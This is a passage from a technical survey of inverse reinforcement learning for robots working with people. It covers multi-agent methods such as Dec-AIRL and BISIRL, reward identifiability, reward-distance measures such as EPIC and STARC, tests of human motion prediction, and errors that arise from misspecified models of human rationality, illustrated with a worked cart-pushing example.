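In the last case, each car was penalized when the other's estimate of its reward was wrong, so it had a reason to make its intentions clear. The cars did not collide when the penalty weight was 1 or 10, and collided once when it was 0.1.

N-PACE must be given the other player's learning rule and starting beliefs. Two cars from the same manufacturer could share this information, but a robot working with a person would have to guess it. The experiments included a task in which a human and an automated system land a spacecraft together, but the human was simulated too.

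A robot that only needs to act well may be able to avoid the inverse problem. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a method that adjusts a machine's behaviour using only the person's actions. In experiments, it consistently converged to the minimum of a cost function that the researchers had assigned to the participants. The method could suit an exoskeleton that has to reduce the effort of walking, but it doesn't produce a reward that the robot could use in a new task.

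### Teams whose members see different things

Most of these methods assume that the robot observes the full state, including everything relevant about the person. *Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) drops this assumption for teams with a common goal. It uses a decentralised Markov decision process, in which the players share a reward but each acts only on their own local observations.

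Dec-AIRL learns from recordings of two people working together. It trains a simulated team adversarially, much as GAIL trains a single robot, and uses a classifier's output as the shared reward. During training, the algorithm evaluates states using both team members' observations, but each member's policy receives only that member's observations. After training, the robot takes over one person's role.

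In one test, a simulated robot arm fed a person who also moved towards the spoon. The researchers added an error to the person's observed position when they tested the policies. The demonstrations came from a trained pair of simulated agents. The two rival methods, MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL, needed the full state.

| Method | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts or other conflicts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
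| Demonstrators | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The study did not compare the learned rewards with the true one, so the advantage may come mostly from giving the robot a policy that doesn't rely on information it lacks. In a second test, a real robot arm sorted imitation onions with a person after learning from four pairs of people. Together, the person and robot found 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% when the robot used MA-AIRL. This is weak evidence because each method had only five sessions of ten onions. The sorting model was also discrete, with 96 local states and six actions for each player, and a separate motion planner handled the continuous movement.

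When the person and the robot have different reward functions, the robot needs a separate estimate of the person's reward function and must learn how to act at the same time.

### BISIRL's two loops

Mao and colleagues designed BISIRL, an algorithm published in 2026, for this problem. The robot observes its own reward after each action but not the person's. It keeps two sets of reward parameters, θ_H for the person and θ_R for itself, which together determine their joint policy.

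Mao and colleagues have the robot learn θ_R, even though it already observes its own reward, so that the joint policy always corresponds to some Markov game. In practice, θ_R is a setting that the robot adjusts until the joint policy earns it a high real reward.

The inner loop fits the person's reward by maximum likelihood, with θ_R held fixed. It minimises

L(θ_R, θ_H) = −Σ log π(a_R, a_H | s) + (λ/2)‖θ_H‖²

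where the sum covers the recorded actions and λ sets a small penalty on large parameters. The outer loop adjusts θ_R to minimise

f = −E[Σ γʰ r_R]

which is the negative of the robot's expected total reward, with h counting the steps. One round works as follows:

1. The robot carries out its part of the joint policy with the person, who acts on their true reward, and records the interaction.
2. It takes a few gradient steps on θ_H. For a linear reward, the gradient is the expected features minus the recorded features, plus λθ_H.
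3. It estimates how a change in θ_R would affect its own total reward, and adjusts θ_R.

The robot collects new interactions in every round because the person may respond differently to a different policy. The number of inner steps grows slowly, to two by round 100 and five by round 10,000.

Step 3 is the difficult one because changing θ_R also changes the best fit for θ_H. The full gradient is

∇f = ∂f/∂θ_R − (∂²L/∂θ_R∂θ_H)(∂²L/∂θ_H²)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ_H

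The first term is the direct effect of θ_R, and the second is its indirect effect through θ_H. Calculating the second derivatives exactly takes time proportional to the square of the movement's length, so BISIRL estimates them with random perturbations. It changes all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the results.

Suppose a function has two parameters, with derivatives of 3 and 1. Increasing both together gives an estimate of 4 for each derivative. Increasing the first and decreasing the second gives estimates of 2 and −2. Both pairs of estimates are poor, but their average is exactly 3 and 1. Each pair needs only two new policies, and this number stays the same however many parameters there are, whereas changing 100 parameters one at a time would need 200. This greatly reduces computation because BISIRL has to run multi-agent reinforcement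 learning to find each policy.

The same trick works less well for the matrix ∂²L/∂θ_H². In the paper's formula, one random direction produces a matrix whose rows are all multiples of each other. If θ_H has more than one component, this matrix lacks the inverse that the outer loop requires. No single perturbation can solve this, although Mao and colleagues propose choosing suitable perturbations. Averaging over many perturbations, or adding a positive amount to the diagonal of a symmetric version, could make the matrix invertible.

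### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mao and colleagues prove that after K rounds

(1/K) Σ E‖∇f‖² ≤ C/√K

for some constant C. This is the same rate as in Zeng and colleagues' theorem, but the gradient here is that of the robot's total reward, not of the fit to the person's behaviour. The theorem does not limit the error in the person's reward.

The proof also relies on a bound for the average error of the random-perturbation estimates, but applies it to each estimate separately. In the example with derivatives of 3 and 1, the average error is zero, but every estimate is wrong. Estimating f from a limited number of simulated episodes adds further error. The perturbations shrink as 1/k in round k, and the algorithm divides by their size, so the error caused by sampling noise in f grows in proportion to k.

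According to a corollary, if the person's estimated reward is linear, the difference in total reward between their learned policy and their real one shrinks as 1/K^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof depends on the theorem making the learned and real features match, but the theorem is about the robot's total reward, and the inner loop isn't designed to match the features exactly. At an unconstrained minimum of L, the difference in features is λ‖θ_H‖, which is above zero unless θ_H is zero. In the cart example with the robot's push of 0.4, a penalty of λ = 0.01 lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.5, even with unlimited data and the correct model of the robot.

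### Testing BISIRL's assumptions

The theorem requires both estimated rewards to have four continuous derivatives. The proof uses derivatives with respect to the parameters, so a penalty that switches on suddenly when two bodies collide is acceptable if the reward is linear in the penalty's weight. A neural network with smooth activation functions also qualifies, but one with the common ReLU activation does not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

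Mao and colleagues make a stronger assumption when they treat the negative log-likelihood as convex, which ensures that the inner loop has a single solution. This is reasonable for linear rewards under their joint policy. For a neural network, their formula for ∂²L/∂θ_H² contains the second derivatives of the reward, which can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex, and a small λ may not be enough to compensate. The inner loop could then have several solutions, and the outer gradient would depend on which one it found.

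The derivatives in step 3 also treat the recorded interactions as fixed. When θ_R changes, the robot acts differently and the person responds, so the inner loop's data change too. BISIRL collects new data in the next round, but its gradient doesn't account for the person's response.

The largest problem is the equilibrium. The paper first describes two players who choose independently and maximise their own rewards. Its appendix then calculates the joint policy from

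Q(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + r_H(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

This approach uses a single planner to maximise the sum of the two rewards, which is the "one brain" assumption that Muench and colleagues criticised. Its practical advantage is that it always gives one well-defined policy, whereas a real game may have several equilibria, such as one where the pedestrian goes first and another where the car does. A small change in the rewards can then switch the players from one equilibrium to another. However, the planner's solution is generally not an equilibrium of the original game.

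When both rewards use the same features, the joint policy depends only on θ_R + θ_H, so the data can determine the sum but not how to divide it. If θ_R is too high by 1, the best-fitting θ_H is too low by 1, apart from the effects of the penalty and any limits on the parameters.

The error can be large even when the robot's own weight is correct. Suppose the person and the robot play the noisy cart game with true weights of 3 for the person and 8/3 for the robot. Their pushes vary independently, so the total has a variance of 0.26. A single planner with the same weights would coordinate the two pushes, making one smaller whenever the other was larger, which would reduce the variance of the total to 0.08. If the robot fits the planner's model to the real pushes, it attributes the extra variation to a lack of interest in the mark. With its own weight fixed at the true value, it estimates the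 person's weight at about −1, as if they wanted to keep the cart away from the mark.

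## Measuring whether the true reward was recovered

An estimate of −1 for the weight on reaching the mark is easy to reject because the person clearly wants the cart there, but most errors are harder to spot. Two rewards with very different formulas can produce identical behaviour, so a researcher has to know which differences matter before measuring an error.

### Differences that behaviour does not reveal

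Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which action is best. If the cart weights rise from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the best push is still 0.75. Doubling the weights would make a noisily rational person push more consistently, but so would doubling the rationality coefficient β. A robot can therefore recover the scale of the reward only if it already knows β.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best if the number of steps is fixed or the task never ends, but it can if the person decides when to stop. For example, if each step has a reward of −1 and the person can reach a door in 10 steps or 12, the shorter route is better by 2. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step worth 1, so the longer route becomes better by 2.

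Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ = 0.9, a doorway has a potential of 10 and every other place has 0. Entering the doorway now earns an extra 9, and leaving it costs 10. The person leaves one step later, so the discount reduces that cost to 9 and the two cancel. Someone who stays in the doorway loses 1 at every step, and those discounted losses also add up to 9. No route gains or loses anything overall, although the new reward seems to describe a person who loves entering doorways and hates leaving them.

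Random outcomes can also make different rewards impossible to distinguish from behavior if the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose that people who cross a polished floor slip 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for staying upright and −9 for slipping averages zero, and so does a reward of −1 for staying upright and 9 for slipping. A person would cross equally often under either reward, so the robot can't infer whether they like slipping.

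### What a single environment leaves open

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, apart from differences that do not matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a robot that knows a noisily rational person's exact policy π, as well as the dynamics, γ and β. They prove that the robot can choose any value function v it likes and find exactly one reward that fits:

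r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The policy determines the first term but does not restrict v. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state. The person may have taken an action for its immediate reward or for what it made possible later, and the policy alone does not show which.

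Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish weak from strong identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if the robot can recover the total reward of each trajectory from a given start, up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if it can also recover the reward of each state and action. The paper proves that weak identifiability always holds for a person who follows the maximum-entropy model when actions have deterministic outcomes and the starting state is fixed. The probability of each trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so taking logarithms recovers the totals.

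Strong identifiability requires trajectories varied enough for the robot to work out the individual rewards from their totals. Suppose a person walks on a chequered floor for a fixed number of steps, moving to a neighbouring square at every step. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from every black one changes all the totals by the same amount, so the robot can't detect the change. If the person can also stand still on the starting square, trajectories of the same length can visit different mixtures of white and black. Cao and colleagues prove that this extra option is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the episodes are long enough to reach every square, the reward does not change over time and the robot knows what the final state is worth. The robot also has to watch many episodes, because it learns from how behaviour changes as the end approaches.

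When outcomes are random, even weak identifiability can fail. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world where every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the person does. One state could be worth 10 more than all the others, but the person can't make reaching it more likely, so they would choose actions at random, just as if every state were equally good.

Different kinds of data leave different ambiguities about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data from one environment with finitely many states and actions. The comparisons in the table are judgements about which of two movements is better.

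| What the robot observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy with known β | Shaping, and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions the person can never reach |
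| Noisy comparisons of short fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Perfect comparisons of short fragments | At least the scale, and rewards for impossible transitions |

A noisily rational person's error rate shows how much better one movement is than another, whereas perfect comparisons show only which is better. But inferring the size of the difference requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly and each pair to be compared many times. With real people, the errors could just as easily mislead the robot.

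Skalse and colleagues show that most of these ambiguities are harmless if the robot only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, but they matter when the environment changes.

### What a second environment settles

In the cart example, the person's reward of −3(u − 1)² − u² equals −4(u − 0.75)² plus a constant. The second form could describe someone who does not mind effort and likes the cart to stop 0.25 short of the mark. With the mark at 1, these two people push in the same way, so observing more pushes cannot show which reward a person has.

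If the mark moves to 2, the first person pushes by 1.5 on average and the second by 1.75. With a standard deviation of 0.35, this gap reaches two standard errors after about eight pushes. If the mark moves only to 1.1, the averages are 0.825 and 0.85, and the same test takes about 800 pushes. Two environments that differ enough in theory can therefore be too similar to tell the two people apart with a practical number of pushes.

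Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a robot can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes noisily rational people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. The environments can differ in their dynamics or in how much the people discount the future. In the doorway example, a person with the shaped reward and γ = 0.5 would gain 9 on entering and lose only 5 on leaving, after discounting, so they would go out of their way to pass through doorways. If they don't, the robot can rule out the shaped reward.

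*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains Cao and colleagues' condition through shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same wrong reward, because that reward then fits the behaviour in both. The condition rules this out, and it usually holds if actions have varied enough effects, since there is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state. For problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, changing the discount rate is always enough.

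The assumption that the reward stays the same is difficult to satisfy in practice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several people who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount rates. Two pedestrians with different walking speeds might fit this description, but they might also differ in how much they mind being close to a robot. Watching the same person in several rooms is probably safer, if their priorities stay the same.

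If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. That assumption would be wrong for the cart, where effort depends on the push.

Without data from the new environment, an inferred reward may not transfer at all. If someone puts a mat on the polished floor so that nobody slips, the first reward makes crossing worth 1 and the second makes it worth −1, although both explained the earlier crossings equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward can take any value for actions whose outcomes have changed. This kind of ambiguity disappears if the robot can assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

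### Keeping every reward that fits

A robot can keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, instead of choosing one reward. The set always includes a constant reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The set excludes the true reward if the person made even one mistake.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May, allow for mistakes. The robot starts with an upper limit εₖ on how far each person k falls short of the best possible total reward. It keeps the rewards r for which

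max over d of r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

holds for every person. Here dₖ lists the discounted share of time that person k spends on each state and action, and the maximum covers all the ways anyone could behave.

In the cart example, two imperfect demonstrations can narrow θ more than either does alone. Suppose the robot sees pushes of 0.6 and 0.9 and knows that each is at most 0.1 worse than the best push. The first push allows θ between 0.52 and 3.10, and the second allows θ between 2.82 and 25.2. Only values from 2.82 to 3.10 satisfy both, a small range that contains the true value of 3.

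The range of possible θ depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the two pushes allow any θ from 0.46 to 6.26. With a limit of 0.05, which is too strict, no θ satisfies both. The robot would detect that mistake from the contradiction, but with only one of the pushes it would exclude the true value with no sign of an error.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding a person never enlarges the set. The set must shrink if the new person has a low enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has shown before. For example, if earlier demonstrations cover 50 pairs and the new person spends 20% of their time on other pairs, a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is enough. This limit is small because the paper scales rewards to add up to one across all state-action pairs.

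The paper gives two conditions under which the feasible set approaches the rewards that make truly optimal behaviour optimal. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrations comes close to optimal behaviour. The second is that the demonstrations are varied enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward, even if no person is near-optimal. The paper also constructs cases where maximum-entropy inference and a ranking-based method remain wrong by a fixed amount, even when the first condition makes the feasible set's error arbitrarily small.

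These theorems measure error by how badly optimal behaviour scores under the rewards that remain in the set. A constant reward has zero error by this measure, even though a robot maximising it could do anything. The paper therefore adds ways of choosing a more informative reward from the set. Its experiments use a grid world and language models, and its theory assumes finitely many states and actions.

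Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, handle continuous states and actions, but assume that the person behaves optimally. In terms of rewards, r belongs to their feasible set if there is a value function V for which

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

for every state and action, with equality for the actions the person takes. In a continuous space this gives infinitely many conditions. Kamoutsi and colleagues build the reward and V from a fixed list of functions and check the conditions only at randomly sampled states and actions. They then derive how many samples the robot needs for a given accuracy and level of confidence. An extra constraint excludes trivial solutions.

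These guarantees cover bounded spaces in which the dynamics and the reward change gradually, so they do not cover a penalty that switches on when a robot touches someone. The recovered reward nearly explains the person's behaviour but may still differ from their true reward.

### Comparing an estimate with a known reward

When researchers generate the behaviour themselves, they know the ground-truth reward and can score an estimate directly. The simplest score is parameter error, the difference between the inferred and true weights. It makes sense only if both rewards use the same features and scale. It is also the same for equal errors in the weights, even when they affect behaviour by different amounts. Raising θ from 1 to 2 moves the best push from 0.50 to 0.67, but raising θ from 9 to 10 moves it only from 0.90 to 0.91.

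Reward distances compare whole functions and ignore some harmless differences. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020. EPIC first replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses. Any shaping terms cancel in this formula. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

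The chosen distribution can change the result considerably. For the cart with θ = 3, the distance to an estimate of θ = 1.22 is 0.36 if pushes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.06 if they are spread evenly from −5 to 5. The two rewards look similar on the wider range because both mostly penalise unrealistically large pushes. Ignoring scale can also hide errors. A reward ten times too large has an EPIC distance of zero, but at the same β it predicts pushes with a tenth of the true variance.

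STARC (standardised reward comparison), which Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, also removes changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. It then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret. But the calculation uses the environment's dynamics, so two rewards that are close in one environment may not be close in another.

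Regret measures the true reward a user would lose, but only in the situations tested. If the tests include no crowded doorways, misjudging how much people dislike them does not increase the robot's regret.

Many papers instead report the learned policy's return, which is the total true reward it obtains. If the robot plans perfectly for its inferred reward, subtracting this return from the best possible one gives the regret. Otherwise, the score depends on both the inferred reward and how well the policy optimizes it. In Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring task, for example, the controller trained alongside the reward did far better than one trained from scratch on the same reward, so retraining from scratch is the stricter test.

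Behavioural rates, such as collisions per trip, are easy to understand and do not require a known reward. But a robot that never moves may have no collisions. Rare events also take many trips to measure. Even if a robot has no collisions in 300 independent trips, its true collision rate could be about 1%.

A transfer test changes the environment and measures regret or return again. It can expose a recovered reward that worked only in the original setting, but a single change tests only the ambiguities it affects.

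### Two wrong estimates of the same person

These measures can disagree about which estimate is better. In the cart example, where the true value of θ is 3, one estimate was 1.22, when the robot ignored its own push, and another was 8.66, from a single perfect push. Lower is better in every row of the table except the return.

| Measure | θ = 1.22 | θ = 8.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | 1.78 | 5.66 |
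| EPIC distance, with pushes from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Regret | 0.16 | 0.086 |
| Return (best possible: −0.75) | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| Error in the predicted average push | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood lost per new push | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Error in the predicted share of pushes past the mark | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Regret if a heavy load triples the effort penalty | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The estimate of 8.66 has more than three times the parameter error of the underestimate but about half its regret. The best push levels off as θ grows, so a large overestimate changes the robot's push less than a smaller underestimate does. A robot that has to push the cart for the person should use 8.66.

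A robot that has to keep clear of the person's cart would do better with 1.22. An estimate of 8.66 makes the person look much more consistent than they are, so the robot would assign too little probability to ordinary variation. This is why 8.66 loses more log-likelihood, even though it predicts the average push more accurately. The heavy load also reverses the order of the regrets. The person's best push falls to 0.5, but a robot using 8.66 still pushes by 0.74 because it underestimates how much effort matters.

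### A fit can converge to the wrong reward

Both estimates maximise the likelihood the robot was using, so the optimiser did not cause either of these errors. Convergence theorems usually show that the gradient approaches zero or that the likelihood approaches its maximum, not that the maximum lies at the true reward.

More data would correct the estimate of 8.66 but not the one of 1.22. In simulation, a researcher can test whether more data would help by repeating the fit with ten times as many demonstrations. If the error barely changes, the cause is probably the model or an ambiguity in the reward. Starting the optimiser from several different rewards helps tell these apart. If it reaches different rewards with the same likelihood, the data do not determine which reward is correct.

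Zhang and colleagues' likelihood guarantee for neural rewards assumes that the robot already knows the true reward of an action. If this means one action in every state, the assumption supplies the one number per state that Cao and colleagues' formula leaves unknown. The guarantee would then depend on this assumption to identify the reward, but a robot watching a stranger does not have that information.

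Even when the reward is identifiable, an estimate whose likelihood is close to the maximum can be somewhat wrong. In the cart example, every θ from 2.47 to 3.60 has an average log-likelihood within 0.01 of the maximum.

### Predicting how real people move

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so researchers usually fit a reward to some recorded movements and test how well it predicts other movements. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016) did this in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* for people reaching across a shared table. Ten pairs stood side by side and placed coloured balls on pegs in an order the researchers had set, while cameras tracked their joints.

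The method compared each recorded reach with random smooth variations of it to learn weights for smoothness, posture and 16 distances between the two bodies. To predict a new reach, it planned a movement from the person's starting posture to the known target position, and updated the plan as the other person moved. The researchers scored predictions with dynamic time warping, which matches similar points on two paths before measuring the gap between them, so a correct path at the wrong speed is not penalised too heavily.

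The table compares the learned weights with two sets the researchers chose manually. It gives the average error with replanning for the hand and for the upper-body joints.

| Weights | Hand, one target area | Joints, one target area | Hand, several people and targets | Joints, several people and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness only | 18.3 | 70.1 | 10.4 | 40.3 |
| Smoothness and distance from the other person | 20.7 | 77.1 | 14.4 | 55.3 |
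| Learned | 15.5 | 61.7 | 9.5 | 46.4 |

The learned weights did best in three columns but worse than smoothness alone in the last one. As with the cart, the choice of measure affected the ranking. The test with one target area used only seven recorded reaches.

The method predicted well, but not all of its weights were meaningful. It gave high weights to distances involving the person's pelvis, but participants hardly moved their pelvis, so these weights had little effect on the predictions. Mainprice and colleagues state that they wanted a practical model for prediction, not the true cost. They also point out that the weights are uninformative if the features leave out what the person cares about.

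The researchers then tested the weights learned from pairs of people on 15 participants who worked beside a PR2 robot. The robot followed a fixed sequence of movements designed to get in the way. The learned weights predicted the participants' 2,120 reaches better than both alternatives in each of the eight runs. This is reasonable evidence that the weights transfer from a human partner to a robot, although the robot did not use the predictions or respond to the person. Predictions also improved over the runs as participants hesitated less. The weights stayed the same, so the prediction error partly reflected how used to the robot the participants were.

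### Predicting and joining a crowd

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, used Levine and Koltun's local method to infer a single cost for a whole crowd. The cost had four features: acceleration, deviation from each person's desired velocity, closeness to others and risk of collision. They trained two versions on 22 recordings of 4.8 seconds each from a shopping mall. One version penalised squared acceleration, and the other penalised roughly the magnitude of acceleration.

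The two versions gave very different weights. Departing from the desired velocity had 0.04 times the weight of acceleration in the first version and 7.5 times in the second. Both still predicted pedestrians' positions on a university campus better than a model that assumed each person's velocity stayed constant. The first was more accurate at short range and the second at longer range. Predictive accuracy alone is therefore little evidence that either set of weights reflects the pedestrians' true priorities.

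Held-out tests can also be easier than they look. For the mall recordings, Gonon and Billard started the optimiser from the path each person really took, so it only had to stay near the right answer. They call the result a modelling error instead of a prediction error. For the campus data, the optimiser started without the real path, but they had worked out each person's destination from the second half of the walk, whereas a robot meeting someone in a corridor would have to guess it.

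Gonon and Billard also counted how often two people came within 0.4 metres of each other. On the campus, this happened twice in the real recordings, four times in the first version's predictions and never in the second version's. The constant-velocity model produced 38. A count of zero is ideal for a robot's own driving but slightly too low for a model of how people walk.

In five trials, a robotic wheelchair used the second version to drive about 15 metres along a busy corridor. It completed four, and a supervisor stopped the other when the wheelchair tried to pass too close to a distracted pedestrian. With so few trials, the true rate of such interventions could be from about 1% to 72%. Pedestrians also adapted to the wheelchair more than it adapted to them, which partly explains the low number of conflicts.

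### Assigned goals and ratings

Researchers can establish part of the ground truth by telling people what to aim for, then compare the robot's inference with that goal. Mainprice and colleagues assigned the next peg, and Bajcsy and colleagues showed participants the ideal movement before they corrected the robot arm. But people's own preferences about effort, comfort and distance from the robot remain unknown. Mainprice and colleagues gave their predictor the target, so their study tested how people reach, not whether a robot can infer where they are reaching.

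Researchers can also ask people directly to rate whether the robot did what they wanted. These ratings can reveal discomfort that path error would miss, but people can rate only the behaviour they see. Their ratings may also reflect something other than the reward, such as the "student" label in Malik and colleagues' pilot study.

A more informative test would be to plan a movement with each candidate reward in a new setting and ask the person which movement they prefer. If two rewards lead to the same movement there, the researchers can change the setting until the movements differ.

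## Errors from a wrong model of the person

A robot that infers a reward has to assume something about how people turn rewards into behaviour. If the assumption is false, the estimate can settle on a wrong reward, however many demonstrations the robot collects. This error adds to the ambiguities that remain even when the assumption is correct.

### Mistaking steadiness for motivation

Suppose the robot in the cart example keeps assuming that β = 1 while it watches three people who all have θ = 3 but different true values of β. All three push by 0.75 on average, but the spread of their pushes differs. The table shows the estimate of θ that the robot would reach with unlimited data, and the regret if it then pushes the cart for the person.

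| True β | Average squared distance from the mark | Estimate of θ | Robot's push | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The robot mistakes a steady hand for strong motivation, as it did with the single perfect push, and a shaky hand for indifference. Overestimating the person's rationality does about eight times as much harm here as underestimating it by the same factor, which agrees with what Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues found when they gave QVIRL the wrong β.

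This error is easy to repair because the average push contains information that the fit does not use. If the robot also fits the weight on effort, it estimates weights of 12 and 4 for the steady person and 0.75 and 0.25 for the shaky one. Both pairs have the correct ratio of 3 to 1, so the robot pushes by 0.75. Estimating β while keeping the effort weight at 1 also works.

A systematic mistake by the person is harder to deal with. Suppose someone with θ = 3 wrongly believes that the cart moves only 0.8 times as far as they push it. They push by 0.82 on average, with a variance of 0.17. A robot that fits both θ and β can reproduce this distribution exactly with θ = 4.6 and β = 0.52, so nothing in the pushes shows that the inferred reward is wrong.

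### Separating goals from biases

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the difficulty is completely general. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The robot observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, the robot therefore can't rule out any reward by observing the person.

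The same problem arises for the cart with a less extreme planner. Someone with θ = 3 who pushes optimally and someone with θ = 1 who always pushes 1.5 times as far as they should will both push by 0.75. If the mark moves to 2, both push by 1.5. Doubling the effort penalty would separate them, since the first person would push by 0.6 and the second by 0.5. But a push of 0.6 is also consistent with θ = 1 and a bias that grows with the load. A second environment can resolve many ambiguities when the model of the person is right, but it may not help here.

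The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find that absurd explanations do very well:

- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
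- The person gets −1 for whatever they happen to do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations takes only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. Every explanation already contains that description, because applying its planner to its reward produces it, so these three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. For example, the explanation that a person wants the cart at the mark is about as simple as the explanation that they want it far away but always do the opposite of what they want.

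Armstrong and Mindermann argue less rigorously that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they state this as a conjecture. They support it mainly by noting that real biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the bias would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

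People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think a robot could start from a small number of them. Assuming that nobody consistently does the opposite of what they want would rule out the reversed cart pusher, but not the one who pushes too far.

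A robot could also try to learn the biases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe two earlier findings. Rohin Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that learning biases from demonstrations of similar tasks is difficult without prior knowledge. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in 2021 that if a robot knows what kind of bias a person has, it can sometimes infer the reward better from that person than from a perfect demonstrator.

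Researchers can also give people a goal, measure how their behaviour departs from it, and use the result to interpret their behaviour in other tasks. This assumes that people show the same bias in those tasks. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem, because their answers can change with the order of the questions. The argument rules out inferring rewards without assumptions. People who build robots already make assumptions, so they need to know how wrong those assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

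### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for finite sets of states and actions, assuming unlimited data. They use two standards of success. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

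| What the robot assumes | When the ranking is still right | When the optimal policies are still right |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | Never guaranteed | Only if the person takes every optimal action and no others |
| The person is noisily rational, with hard values | If only β is wrong | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| The person maximises causal entropy | If only the weight on entropy is wrong | In some other cases too, but these have no simple description |

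The middle row shows that the robot can have the wrong formula for people's errors and still find the right optimal policies, as long as people choose the best actions most often. The first row gives a good reason not to assume that people behave perfectly.

The tolerance for a wrong β holds only if the robot's model can reproduce the behaviour the robot observes, so the cart estimates of 0.85 and 5.88 do not contradict the theorem. With β = 1 and the effort weight fixed at 1, no value of θ gives both an average push of 0.75 and the steady person's variance of 0.03. Fitting the effort weight as well lets the model match both values and restores the correct ranking.

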